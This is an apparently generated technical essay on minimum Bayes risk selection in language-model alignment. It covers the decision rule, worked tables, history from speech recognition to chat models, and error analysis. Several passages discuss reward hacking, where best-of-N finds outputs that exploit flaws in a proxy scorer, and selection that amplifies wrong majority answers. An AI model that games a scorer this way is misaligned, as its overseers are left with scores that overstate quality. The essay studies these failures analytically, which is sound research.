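# Minimum Bayes risk selection as an alignment mechanism and how it fails

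## What minimum Bayes risk selection is and how it is used to align models

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection is a method for choosing one response from several that a language model generates for the same prompt. It samples a batch of responses from the model's probability distribution, scores each one using the others as reference answers, and keeps the one with the highest average score. The idea comes from statistical decision theory. Researchers applied it to speech recognition in the 1990s and to machine translation in the early 2000s. They now also apply it to chat models as one of several techniques for alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people want.

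Which response is selected depends heavily on the scoring function. Early systems counted matching words. Current ones often use a second trained model, which makes errors, and picking the top scorer from dozens of responses may favour those that the model overrates. But averaging over many comparisons might cancel some of the errors, or pull the choice toward safe, middling answers.

### The decision rule

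Take a prompt *x*, a candidate answer *h* and a reference answer *y*. A loss function *L(y, h)* gives the cost of answering *h* when the right answer is *y*. Nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the rule weights each possible *y* by its probability. The weighted average is the risk of *h*, and the rule picks the candidate with the least of it:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_{h} \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, L(y, h)$$

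Most recent work turns the sign around and speaks of a utility, a function *u(h, y)* that scores a candidate against a reference text, with *u = −L*. Least expected loss then becomes greatest expected utility:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\,[\,u(h, y)\,]$$

The distribution *p* should describe the answers that competent people would give. Kumar and Byrne, in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, defined the risk over a distribution of human-quality translations, then replaced that distribution with a statistical translation model because the true one is unavailable. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, still make the same substitution. The choice is therefore optimal only relative to the model's probabilities, which stand in for the range of good answers, and the utility, which stands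 in for human judgement.

No program can sum over every possible text, so in practice it works with samples:

1. Draw *N* candidates from the model.
2. Draw *M* pseudo-references, which are further samples from the model that stand in for the missing human reference.
3. Fill a table with *N* rows and *M* columns, where each cell holds the utility of one candidate against one pseudo-reference.
4. Average each row.
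5. Return the candidate whose row has the highest average.

Usually the same samples serve as both candidates and pseudo-references. In *It's MBR All the Way Down*, Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) give a reason to use separate sets: the pseudo-references should cover the model's whole range of outputs so that the averages are accurate, but the candidates only need to come from the higher-quality part of that range.

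When the same *N* samples serve as both candidates and references, the table has *N²* cells, so 30 samples need 900 comparisons and 128 need 16,384. A symmetric utility would let the program compute half the table and copy the rest, but as Sakai and colleagues point out, common metrics such as BLEU (which counts shared word sequences) and COMET (a trained translation metric) give different scores when candidate and reference are swapped. Some faster approximations reduce the computation to roughly linear in the number of samples.

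The procedure can only return a response the model has already written. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) points out that there is no tractable way to average raw text, so ordinary MBR selection can do no better than the least risky response in the batch, even if all thirty candidates are bad.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28. B and C are similar in content, and the utility between them is 0.8. A is different from both, and its utility against either is 0.1. Every answer has a utility of 1 against itself.

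| Candidate | Against A (0.40) | Against B (0.32) | Against C (0.28) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.460 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.584 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.576 |

For B the sum is 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 1 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.584, and the rule picks B, although A is the mode (the single most probable output). A's score includes 0.40 from its own probability but almost nothing from the other two outputs. B's own probability contributes only 0.32, but its similarity to C adds 0.224. B scores only 0.008 higher than C, so in a small batch either could come out ahead, depending on which was sampled more often.

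If we instead use a stricter utility, which is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, the expected utilities equal the probabilities, 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28, and MBR selects A. Choosing the mode is therefore MBR selection with an exact-match utility. Kumar and Byrne considered the corresponding loss "very harsh", since it penalizes a good translation that differs from the reference as much as a terrible one.

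B wins because the utility of B against C is 0.8. If that value fell below about 0.36, A would be the choice again. The utility function determines whether B and C count as nearly the same answer, and a trained utility function can get this wrong.

### Other ways to choose an output

Greedy decoding produces one output by taking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at each step, but it doesn't always find the mode. Suppose B and C open with the same word and A opens with a different one. The shared word has probability 0.60, so greedy decoding takes it and ends at B. MBR also chooses B, but greedy decoding does so only because B and C happen to share a first word, and it would choose a different output if they didn't. Systems designed to find the mode usually approximate it with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial outputs at each step.

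Best-of-*N* is the method most similar to minimum Bayes risk selection. It also draws *N* samples, but it scores each one once with a reference-free scorer and returns the highest-scoring sample, so it needs *N* scores and no table. The choice doesn't depend on how often an answer appears. If C scores highest, best-of-*N* returns C, even if C appeared once in a thousand draws.

The scorer in best-of-*N* is often a reward model, which developers train on human preferences to score a response to a prompt without any reference. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) distinguishes the gold reward, which would reflect users' preferences perfectly, from the proxy reward that developers have in practice.

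An AI judge is a language model instructed to grade responses. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used Prometheus-2-7B, which takes a prompt, a scoring rubric, a candidate and a reference, and outputs a written explanation and a score from 1 to 5. The same judge can run best-of-*N* without the reference, or serve as an MBR utility with a pseudo-reference in its place. This makes judges convenient for comparing the two methods on equal terms. Ordinary reward models don't allow this comparison because they don't take a reference as input.

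### From speech recognition to chat models

This line of work began because speech recognisers returned the most probable sentence, while the field graded transcripts by counting wrong words. *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring* (Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub, 1997) showed that the most probable sentence need not have the fewest expected word errors, particularly when the recogniser makes many of them, and presented an algorithm that minimised expected word errors directly. *Task dependent loss functions in speech recognition* (Goel and Byrne, 1999) described a general strategy of this kind, in which the loss comes from whatever measure the task uses. Goel and Byrne followed it with a journal article, *Minimum Bayes-risk automatic speech recognition* (2000). *Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Goel, Kumar and Byrne, 2004) set out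 the speech version, in which the loss is the number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn one transcript into another.

In 2004 Kumar and Byrne applied the rule to machine translation. They took the 1,000 likeliest English translations of each Chinese news sentence and re-ranked them under several losses to find what they called a "consensus translation". A system usually did best on the measure it had used as its loss. Selecting for BLEU raised BLEU slightly, from 31.2 to 31.5, but brought no real improvement on the other three measures. Since these first translation experiments, it has been an open question how much of a gain reflects better output and how much reflects a closer fit to the metric.

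The method was then little used in neural translation for some years, until *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) revived it in the form that most people now use. The single most probable output of a neural translation system was often the empty string. Eikema and Aziz attributed this more to the search for the mode than to the model. When they drew 1,000 random samples per sentence, the empty string appeared about once, if at all. For many sentences all 1,000 samples were different, so frequency could not separate the empty string from a good translation. Scoring the samples against each other with a utility does separate them, because the empty string resembles none of the other samples and so has a very low row average.

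Their test used 30 samples and METEOR, a word-matching metric, as the utility. The method beat beam search on average for the language pairs with little training data, but fell short on news translation between English and German (34.4 against 37.1). The results were also scored with METEOR, which favors a method that selects for it, so the wins are weaker evidence than they look and the shortfall is stronger evidence. Speech researchers have since returned to the sampling version as well, for instance in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025).

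Bertsch and colleagues then argued that people had been using the method under other names. The best-known case is self-consistency, in which a language model works through a problem several times and the program returns the most frequent final answer. This is MBR selection with a utility of 1 when two final answers match and 0 when they don't, and other kinds of majority voting can be described in the same way. When a majority vote over numerical answers goes wrong, the fault lies with what the model tends to say, because the utility is almost never wrong about whether two answers agree. With a learned utility, either the model or the utility could be at fault.

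### Three uses in alignment

The most direct use is to pick a response at run time. Wu and colleagues drew 30 candidates from a chat model, had the judge score each against the others, and returned the one with the highest score. This leaves the chat model unchanged, but each response takes more computing time, most of it for comparing the candidates.

MBR selection can also restrain a reward model. Best-of-*N* is prone to reward hacking, where the search finds responses that score well with the proxy and that people do not in fact prefer. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, added the average utility to the reward as a kind of leash:

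$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \; R(x, y) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y'} u(y, y')$$

Here *R* is the reward model's score and *u* measures how similar two responses are in meaning. When *β* is zero, this is best-of-*N*, and as *β* grows without limit, it approaches MBR selection. In between, a response needs both a good reward and some resemblance to the model's typical responses. On held-out development prompts, the best *β* ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the dataset and the reward model, partly because reward models use different scales.

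Minimum Bayes risk selection can also provide preference pairs for training. Wu and colleagues drew 12 candidates for each of 3,000 prompts and paired the candidates with the highest and lowest average utility. They then trained the model to prefer the higher scorer using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. They did this for three rounds, with fresh prompts each time. Afterwards the model could answer in a single pass, without generating and comparing candidates. Jinnai and colleagues also built pairs, using the response with the highest combined score as the preferred one and the response with the lowest reward as the rejected one.

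A more recent variant, test-time reinforcement learning, uses agreement as the reward. The model answers an unlabelled question many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the majority. *CoRE* (Mehrish, 2026) replaces the vote with a graph that also accounts for how similar the reasoning is and how confident the model was, and includes majority voting as a special case. In all of these methods, the selection rule shapes the model's weights, so a mistake in selection also affects later responses.

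### Three possible outcomes and how to measure them

Selection with an imperfect utility may make outputs conservative, hide errors, or amplify them. Measuring any of these effects requires a baseline, and the natural one is a random sample from the same model on the same prompt. Greedy decoding is a worse baseline because it is already a selection rule with its own biases.

An output is conservative if it lies nearer the centre of the samples than an ordinary sample does, or if it drops specific content that ordinary samples contain. On the first condition, Jinnai and colleagues drew 128 responses per prompt, turned each into a vector with an embedding model, and found that a response's average utility fell as its distance from the centre grew, with a correlation of −0.85 when they used ten dimensions. Their utility was similarity under the same embedding model, so a strong correlation was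 almost guaranteed. A better test would measure distance with something other than the utility. One can test the second condition by counting names, numbers and dates in the selected outputs and in ordinary samples.

MBR selection can also choose a response that breaks the prompt's instructions. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps dropping its connection. The prompt asks for either repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Most samples follow this instruction. MBR selection with BLEURT, a trained similarity metric, picks the one response that mixes the two, because it resembles both groups. The paper measures this problem with cluster optimality, the share of cases in which MBR selects the same response from all the samples as it would from a single group of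 similar ones. On test sets that the researchers built to contain such groups, cluster optimality was 48% with BLEURT and 36% with BERTScore, another similarity metric. The paper acknowledges that a compromise is sometimes right, for example when the answer could be either of two things.

An error is **hidden** relative to a particular evaluation if scores rise after selection while that evaluation cannot detect the damage. Proving that an error is hidden requires a second evaluation that does detect it, which can be an off-target metric (one that was not used as the utility), human raters, or a count of some known kind of mistake. The test is whether the first measure improves while the second gets worse.

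When rewards come from a majority vote, high overall reward accuracy can hide the fact that wrong answers are being rewarded. If 8 of 32 answers to a problem agree on the same wrong answer, 3 are right, and the other 21 are scattered wrong answers, the vote rewards only the 8. Reward accuracy is still 66%, because the 21 scattered answers correctly earn zero, but every rewarded answer is wrong. *TRUER* (2026) found the same pattern in an audit of real training on mathematics problems. Overall reward accuracy stayed high, but rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of the remaining reward errors in the last stretch of training.

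An error is **amplified** if it is more common in selected outputs than in ordinary samples, or if it becomes more common with training. In the A, B, C example, suppose B and C share a wrong date. The error then appears in 60% of ordinary samples and in every selected output. If only A had the wrong date, selection would reduce the error rate from 40% to 0%. On any single prompt, the rate after selection can only be 0% or 100%, so the comparison has to cover many prompts. It should also treat each kind of error separately, because selection can make most kinds rarer and still make one more common.

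Showing that an error grows with training requires measuring it at every round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this growth happens under majority voting. A popular wrong answer wins the vote, the model is rewarded for giving it, and the answer's share of the next vote rises. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that earlier work treated wrong majority labels as a fixed property and did not examine their decline during training. Comparing results only before and after training would miss an error that rose and later fell. It would also miss a question on which the model still sometimes gave the right answer for several rounds before it stopped.

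## Theory: which answer the rule selects

If the utility scores one answer against another exactly as people would, the selected answer depends on the model's probabilities and on how the utility gives partial credit. That answer can still be vague or harmful, or a text that the model almost never writes.

### The mode and the medoid

*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* shows that with an exact-match utility, the rule returns the mode, and the remaining risk is one minus the mode's probability. Sakai and colleagues express mode-seeking and ordinary MBR selection in one formula with four parameters. When all four are zero, the utility has no effect and the formula reduces to searching for the mode.

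This is hard to use on whole texts because long texts rarely repeat among the samples. In Eikema and Aziz's test, all 1,000 sampled translations were different for 46.7% of the English-to-German news sentences and 86.8% of the Nepali-to-English test sentences, so all the candidates for those sentences tie.

A graded similarity breaks the tie. If the maximum of *u* is 1, then 1 − *u* behaves roughly like a distance, and the candidate with the highest average utility has the smallest average distance from the samples. That candidate is the medoid, and Jinnai and colleagues describe MBR selection this way.

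The medoid must be one of the samples, but the best possible answer may not be among them. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding and System Combination* (Xu, Povey and colleagues, 2010) gives a small speech example in which each letter stands for a word and the loss is the number of wrong words.

| Sentence | Model probability | Expected wrong words | Chance that the sentence is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
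| A B C | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| A D X | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| A D Y | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| A D C | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The sentence with the fewest expected word errors is A D C, even though the model gives it zero probability. It has exactly one word wrong, whichever of the model's possible outputs is correct. A program that minimizes expected word errors but can only return the model's own outputs chooses A D X or A D Y, while a program that selects the mode returns A B C.

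Similarly, when the answer is a list, a loss that counts errors correctly can favour giving no answer. *Task-Awareness* shows that if the loss counts the items on which two sets disagree, the best set contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples. If a model names one item per sample, and names three different items equally often, no item reaches half, so the best set is empty. The empty set makes exactly one error (an omission) whichever item is right, whereas naming one of the three makes 1.33 errors on average.

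### When one answer has half the probability

The choice of loss matters less when the model is confident. Schlüter, Scharrenbach and colleagues (2005), in *Bayes risk minimization using metric loss functions*, showed that when one output has more than half the probability, minimizing Bayes risk under any metric loss selects that output. *Does the cost function matter in Bayes decision rule?* (2012) derives similar conditions for string recognition in general, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

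A loss is a metric if it is zero only between identical outputs, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third output is never shorter than the direct route. Word edit distance is an example. Let *m* be an output with probability *p(m)* of at least ½, let *h* be any other output, and write *R* for expected loss. Then

$$R(h) - R(m) = p(m)\,L(m,h) + \sum_{y \neq m} p(y)\,[\,L(y,h) - L(y,m)\,]$$

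$$\geq p(m)\,L(m,h) - (1 - p(m))\,L(m,h) = (2p(m) - 1)\,L(m,h) \geq 0$$

The first line separates the case where *m* is the right answer. The second uses the triangle inequality. Because *L(y, m)* is at most *L(y, h)* + *L(h, m)*, each bracket is at least −*L(m, h)*. Therefore, no other output can have a lower expected loss than *m*.

When *p(m)* is below ½, the same algebra shows that the mode's expected loss exceeds that of *h* by at most (1 − 2*p(m)*) *L(m, h)*. If the mode has probability 0.45, this bound is a tenth of the distance between the mode and *h*.

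For losses that take whole-number values, such as word errors, a weaker condition is also sufficient. *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors* (Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney, 2010) shows that the mode is still the best choice if twice its probability, plus the probabilities of all outputs one error away from it except the likeliest, is at least 1. A transcript with probability 0.40 would qualify if four variants, each differing from it by one word, had probability 0.10 each, since 0.80 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 1.10.

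How often the conditions hold depends heavily on transcript length. On Wall Street Journal sentences, which averaged 16 words, one transcript had at least half the probability in 76.6% of cases. On English speeches from the European Parliament, cut into segments that averaged 39 words, the figure was 16.3%. The mode and the two minimum-risk methods tested chose the same transcript for 95.8% of the first set and 73.5% of the second, so they often agree even when the proved conditions do not hold. The transcript probabilities are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers rescaled them to sum to one over a list of 10,000 transcripts.

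When the model is confident, then, a mistaken utility selects the same answer as a perfect one, as long as both corresponding losses are metrics. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.55, MBR selection returns that answer under every metric, because the theorem depends on the model's probabilities and not on which answer is correct.

Long responses almost never meet the condition as whole texts. Even if a model gave each word of a 400-word response a probability of 0.998, the whole response would have a probability of only about 0.45. The theorem applies more naturally to short final answers, which a program can extract from longer texts and compare.

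The result also extends, in a weaker form, to groups of paraphrases. Suppose that 80% of the probability lies within a distance of 0.1 of some response *m*. By the same triangle argument, any response more than about 0.27 away from *m* has a higher expected loss than *m* does. The selected response may therefore be a different paraphrase, but it must lie within about 0.27 of *m*. Goldman and Witzgall (1970) showed something similar for placing warehouses and other facilities in *A Localization Theorem for Optimal Facility Placement*. A region with at least half of the customers contains a best site if it also meets a further condition.

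### How a vague answer can win

When no answer has a majority, one that partly agrees with all the others can beat the answers people might want. Suppose answers A and B name different years for the same event, and a vague answer V names only the decade. A and B have a utility of 0.1 against each other, and V has a utility of 0.55 against both.

| Candidate | Against A (0.45) | Against B (0.40) | Against V (0.15) | Expected utility |
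| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.5725 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.5275 |
| V | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.6175 |

V wins, although it is the least probable of the three, because it is never far from whichever answer turns out to be right. It does not belong to a group of similar answers that together outnumber the mode, as the winner did in the earlier example with answers A, B and C.

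The first of the example's two premises is that neither A nor B has a majority. With these utilities, V's lead over A is 0.45 × (1 − 2*p*(A)), which is positive exactly when A has less than half the probability. The loss 1 − *u* is a metric here, so the half-probability theorem applies. Because V lies exactly halfway between A and B, its lead of 0.045 is the largest the theorem allows.

The other premise is that the utility gives vague answers enough partial credit. With the probabilities in the table, V needs a utility of at least about 0.49 against A and B to win. If that utility were 0.40, V would score 0.49 and A would win with 0.55.

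V's own probability hardly matters as long as at least one sample contains it. If three incompatible answers have probability 0.33 each and V has 0.01, with the same utilities as before, V's expected utility is about 0.55 and each of the others has about 0.40. V appears in about 26% of 30-sample batches and about 72% of 128-sample batches, and when it appears in the larger batch, it nearly always wins. With 128 samples, the rule would therefore usually select an answer that the model gives once in a hundred tries, and drawing more samples makes this more likely.

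Selecting a vague answer is a failure only when the utility rates vague answers more highly than people would, and the fault is then in the utility rather than the rule. If the utility is right, the vague answer is a reasonable choice, because someone who asks for the year gets some use out of the decade, and the alternative is a date that is probably wrong.

V can beat even an answer with majority probability if the utility gives V enough credit. If V's credit rises to 0.7 and the probabilities are 0.55 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.10 for V, then A scores 0.655 and V scores 0.73. This does not contradict the theorem, because 1 − *u* is no longer a metric. The distance from A to B is 0.9, but the distance through V is only 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, which violates the triangle inequality.

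Common utilities, such as cosine similarity, break the rules for a metric in this way. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embedding vectors. If A and B point at right angles and V lies midway between them, V has a similarity of about 0.71 to each, so a rare V can beat an answer that has up to about 70% of the probability. COMET is not symmetric, and the version that Jinnai and colleagues used also judges quality directly from the source sentence. The half-probability theorem therefore holds for word errors and exact answers but is only a rough guide for learned similarities.

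### Closeness to the samples

Jinnai and colleagues explain more formally in what sense the selected response is central. Their proposition uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another by moving probability between responses. Moving a unit of probability from *y* to *y′* takes *C(y, y′)* work, which they set to −*u(y, y′)*. They use this distance to compare a policy that always returns *y* with the distribution of the *N* samples, each weighted 1/*N*.

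Normally one has to search over many ways of moving the earth to find the cheapest. Here all of it starts at *y*, and each sample must receive exactly 1/*N* of it, so there is only one way:

$$W(\delta_y, \hat{p}) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y'} C(y, y') = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{y'} u(y, y')$$

The left side is the distance from "always return *y*" to the samples, and the right side is minus the average utility of *y*. The response with the highest average utility is therefore the one closest to the sample distribution. This is the medoid result in other notation, and it holds for any utility, good or bad. It uses "distance" loosely, since −*u* is negative whenever two texts are similar. Adding a constant to −*u* can remove the negative values without changing the ranking, but it does not guarantee symmetry or the triangle inequality.

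In the vague-answer example, with 1 − *u* as the cost, the distance is 0.3825 for V, 0.4275 for A and 0.4725 for B. V is closest to the model's distribution even though it is the output the model is least likely to produce. This is possible because the utility defines what counts as close.

A different measure of closeness selects a different output. Researchers often measure how far training has moved a model with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same outputs. For a policy that always returns *y*, the KL divergence from the original model is −log *p(y)*, so the closest single output by that measure is the mode. KL divergence also ignores meaning. In an example from Jinnai and colleagues, it treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as unrelated outputs.

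The correlation between a response's average utility and its distance from the centre was −0.85 with ten principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. It was −0.75 with five components and −0.57 with two. In German-to-English translation, with COMET supplying both the embeddings and the utility, the correlations were weaker, from −0.39 to −0.67. This may be partly because COMET also scores quality directly, which can raise a candidate's score regardless of its distance from the centre.

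The correlation between a response's distance from the centre and its log probability, by contrast, was between 0.08 and 0.10 on the chat prompts, so probability was almost useless for predicting how central a response was.

Being close to the model's samples is also different from being close to what people would write. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, bound the regret, which is the expected utility lost by choosing from *n* model samples instead of choosing the best answer under the human distribution. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

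$$\text{regret} \leq 2\,W(P_{\text{human}}, P_{\text{model}}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{36\sqrt{d \ln d}}{n}$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions in the embedding. The second and third terms come from sampling and shrink as *n* grows. The slower of them falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The Wasserstein term does not depend on *n* at all. If the model's answers differ systematically from people's, extra samples locate the centre of the model's answers more precisely and leave that difference where it was.

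The bound is too loose to be very informative about any particular batch. With 768 dimensions, a common size for sentence embeddings, and 128 samples, the last term alone is about 20, although the utility never exceeds 1. The result supports only the rate of improvement. It also assumes that the utility is an inner product of two embeddings, which excludes COMET and MetricX, another trained translation metric.

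### Mode, centre and caution

People variously describe MBR selection as selecting the most likely answer, the consensus answer, or a safe answer. An answer can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others.

The likeliest answer and the consensus differ partly in scale. Bertsch and colleagues point out that averaging a candidate's similarity to the samples is the same calculation as kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate how densely points fill each region of a space. On this reading, MBR selection looks for a mode in a space of features, such as counts of short word sequences, rather than in the space of whole texts. A thousand different translations may each have a tiny probability and still lie close together in the feature space.

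Which answer the rule selects depends on how narrowly the utility defines similarity. Eikema and colleagues illustrate this with a two-peaked distribution on the number line. With a utility based on squared error, the rule selects the mean, which lies between the peaks, where probability is low. With a narrow kernel, which counts only nearby points as similar, it selects the top of the larger peak. If the rule can choose only among samples, squared error usually makes it select one at the edge of the group around one of the peaks.

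Suppose a model answers 10 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4. The best answer under squared error is 14, which the model never gives. Absolute error is a metric, so the half-probability theorem applies and the best answer is 10. A developer needs a narrow utility to select the most popular of several distinct answers, and a broad one to select a compromise between them.

Neither choice makes the rule cautious about harm, because the rule minimises average risk, which gives no extra weight to the worst case. A candidate that scores 0.9 against 90% of the references and 0 against the rest has an expected utility of 0.81, so it beats a candidate that scores 0.80 against all of them, even if the zeros stand for disasters.

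Similarity between answers also doesn't measure what happens when someone acts on one. Suppose someone describes a mushroom, and 70% of the model's samples are "edible" and 30% are "poisonous". "Edible" is both the mode and the medoid, and with only these two answers every metric loss selects it. If the mushroom is poisonous, someone who eats it because of that answer could die.

Decision theory can handle this case if the loss treats the two mistakes differently. Suppose the loss is 100 for calling a poisonous mushroom edible and 1 for calling an edible one poisonous. The expected losses are then 0.3 × 100 = 30 for "edible" and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for "poisonous", so the rule chooses "poisonous" even though "edible" is the more common answer among the samples. This loss is asymmetric, so it is not a metric. The caution comes entirely from the penalties someone has written into the loss, which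 an ordinary measure of textual similarity does not include.

### Protection against rare bad samples

The argument that centrality is a safeguard relies on bad samples being unusual. Eikema and Aziz argue that occasional pathologies among the samples "pose no threat" to MBR selection. Their example is the empty translation. Depending on the language pair, it appeared at least once in 1,000 samples for 2.8% to 33.3% of test sentences, but hardly ever more than once or twice.

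If a bad output makes up a share *q* of the batch and has an average utility of *s* against everything else, its score is *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*. One bad sample in 30 with *s* = 0.1 scores 0.13, so it loses to an ordinary sample with an average utility of 0.5 against the others, which scores about 0.52. Drawing more samples does not help the bad output, because its expected share of the batch stays the same. In best-of-*N*, by contrast, every extra draw is another chance for reward hacking.

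This advantage should matter most for models that are usually right but sometimes produce garbage. It depends on the bad output being both rare and unlike the others. The vague answer V was only one sample in a hundred, but the rule selected it because it resembled the other samples. A bad output that is common, however, gets support from its own copies.

The rule also treats rare good answers and rare bad answers the same way. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer in 60%. If the utility is exact match on the final answer, the correct answer has an expected utility of 0.05 and the wrong one has 0.60, and no metric on those answers reverses the order.

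## Theory: what averaging does to errors in the scoring function

The results so far assume a utility that scores every pair of texts as people would. Learned utilities make mistakes, and the decision rule is optimal only for the utility it is given, as Daheim and Gurevych point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026). Averaging over pseudo-references can still help because it partly cancels mistakes that vary from one comparison to the next, but it does not cancel those that affect a candidate the same way in every comparison.

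### A simple model of the errors

A small model makes the difference exact. It is only an illustration and does not come from any of the papers discussed here. Write *h* for a candidate, *r* for a pseudo-reference, *u* for the true utility and *û* for the measured one:

$$\hat{u}(h, r) = u(h, r) + a(h) + b(r) + e(h, r)$$

- *a(h)* is the candidate-level error, which favours or penalises a candidate whatever it is compared with. If a utility overrates long answers, every long candidate has a positive *a(h)*.
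- *b(r)* is a reference-level error. Some pseudo-references may draw high scores from every candidate.
- *e(h, r)* is pairwise noise, which varies from one pair to the next and averages zero.

MBR selection averages each candidate's scores over the *M* pseudo-references:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} \hat{u}(h, r_j) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} u(h, r_j) + a(h) + \bar{b} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} e(h, r_j)$$

All candidates are scored against the same pseudo-references, so *b̄* is the same for each and can't change the ranking. If the noise is independent across pairs, the standard deviation of its average falls in proportion to 1/√*M*. A standard deviation of 0.2 per pair becomes 0.1 with 4 pseudo-references and 0.0125 with 256. But *a(h)* appears in all *M* of a candidate's scores, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

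We can split any error this way if we define *a(h)* as the candidate's average error over everything the model might produce as a pseudo-reference. The real assumption is that the noise is independent, which often fails because similar texts get similar scores. For example, a utility that hardly reacts to a wrong date might give 0.95 to a candidate that has 1915 where the reference has 1951, while people would give 0.30. The utility makes no error when the reference also has 1915, so the error depends on the pair. But if 90% of the pseudo-references have 1951, the candidate's score is still 0.585 too high on average, no matter how many pseudo-references we sample.

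More generally, if a candidate's errors against different pseudo-references have correlation *ρ*, the standard deviation of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

With *σ* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.25, this is 0.13 for 4 pseudo-references and 0.10 for 256, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.10. The remaining error behaves like candidate-level error. Cleaning the table of scores has the same problem. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the table's strongest patterns. This can filter out *e(h, r)*, but *a(h)* is identical in every column and so looks like genuine agreement.

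### Pool size means two things

When the same samples serve as candidates and pseudo-references, a larger pool reduces the noise by adding pseudo-references, but it also adds candidates, which makes it more likely that at least one has a large *a(h)*. The largest of *N* independent standard normal errors averages about 1.0 for *N* = 4 and 2.8 for *N* = 256.

This example combines both effects. The candidates' true average utilities have a standard deviation of 0.1, the candidate-level errors 0.05 and the pairwise noise 0.2, and all three are normal and independent. The table gives the selected candidate's expected utility and error, relative to an ordinary sample.

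| Candidates | Pseudo-references | True utility gained | Undeserved score from *a(h)* | Undeserved score from noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.09 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| 256 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 256 | 256 | 0.25 | 0.06 | under 0.01 |

With 256 candidates, going from 4 to 256 pseudo-references raises the true gain, but it also raises the candidate-level error from 0.047 to 0.063. Averaging over more pseudo-references removes noise, so the selection follows the rest of the score more closely, including *a(h)*. Selection therefore amplifies the utility's error here but still improves the output. If the errors are normal and independent, the true utility never falls as the pool grows.

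Rare, large errors, by contrast, can remove most of the benefit of selection as the number of candidates grows. Suppose 1% of a model's responses exploit a flaw in the utility. These responses all get the same score, higher than any ordinary candidate's, but are of ordinary quality. A batch of 4 contains at least one of them about 4% of the time, and a batch of 256 about 92% of the time. If true utility again has a standard deviation of 0.1 and there are no other errors, the selected response is better than an ordinary sample by an average of 0.10 with 4 candidates, 0.15 with 32, and only 0.02 with 256. Extra pseudo-references make no difference, because the flaw is part of *a(h)*.

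This limits the protection against rare bad samples. If the utility gave the empty translation too high a score against every other sample, the empty translation could be selected even if it appeared only once in the batch.

### Best-of-*N* and the overoptimisation curve

Best-of-*N* has no pseudo-references to average over, so the scorer's whole error stays in each candidate's score. If a judge makes errors of the same total size with and without a reference, then under the standard deviations from the table, best-of-*N* with 256 candidates gains 0.12 in true utility, while MBR selection with 256 pseudo-references gains 0.25. MBR's entire advantage comes from cancelling noise, so both methods would gain the same amount if all of the judge's error were candidate-level. Averaging several judge scores per response would also give best-of-*N* some of this advantage, to the extent that the judge's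 errors are random.

Researchers usually measure how hard best-of-*N* selects by its KL divergence from the base model. Rank the model's responses by score, and let *t* be a response's percentile, from 0 to 1. An ordinary sample has a uniform *t*, and the best of *N* samples has density *N t*^(*N*−1). Provided no two responses tie, the divergence is therefore

$$\int_0^1 N t^{N-1} \ln\!\left(N t^{N-1}\right) dt = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

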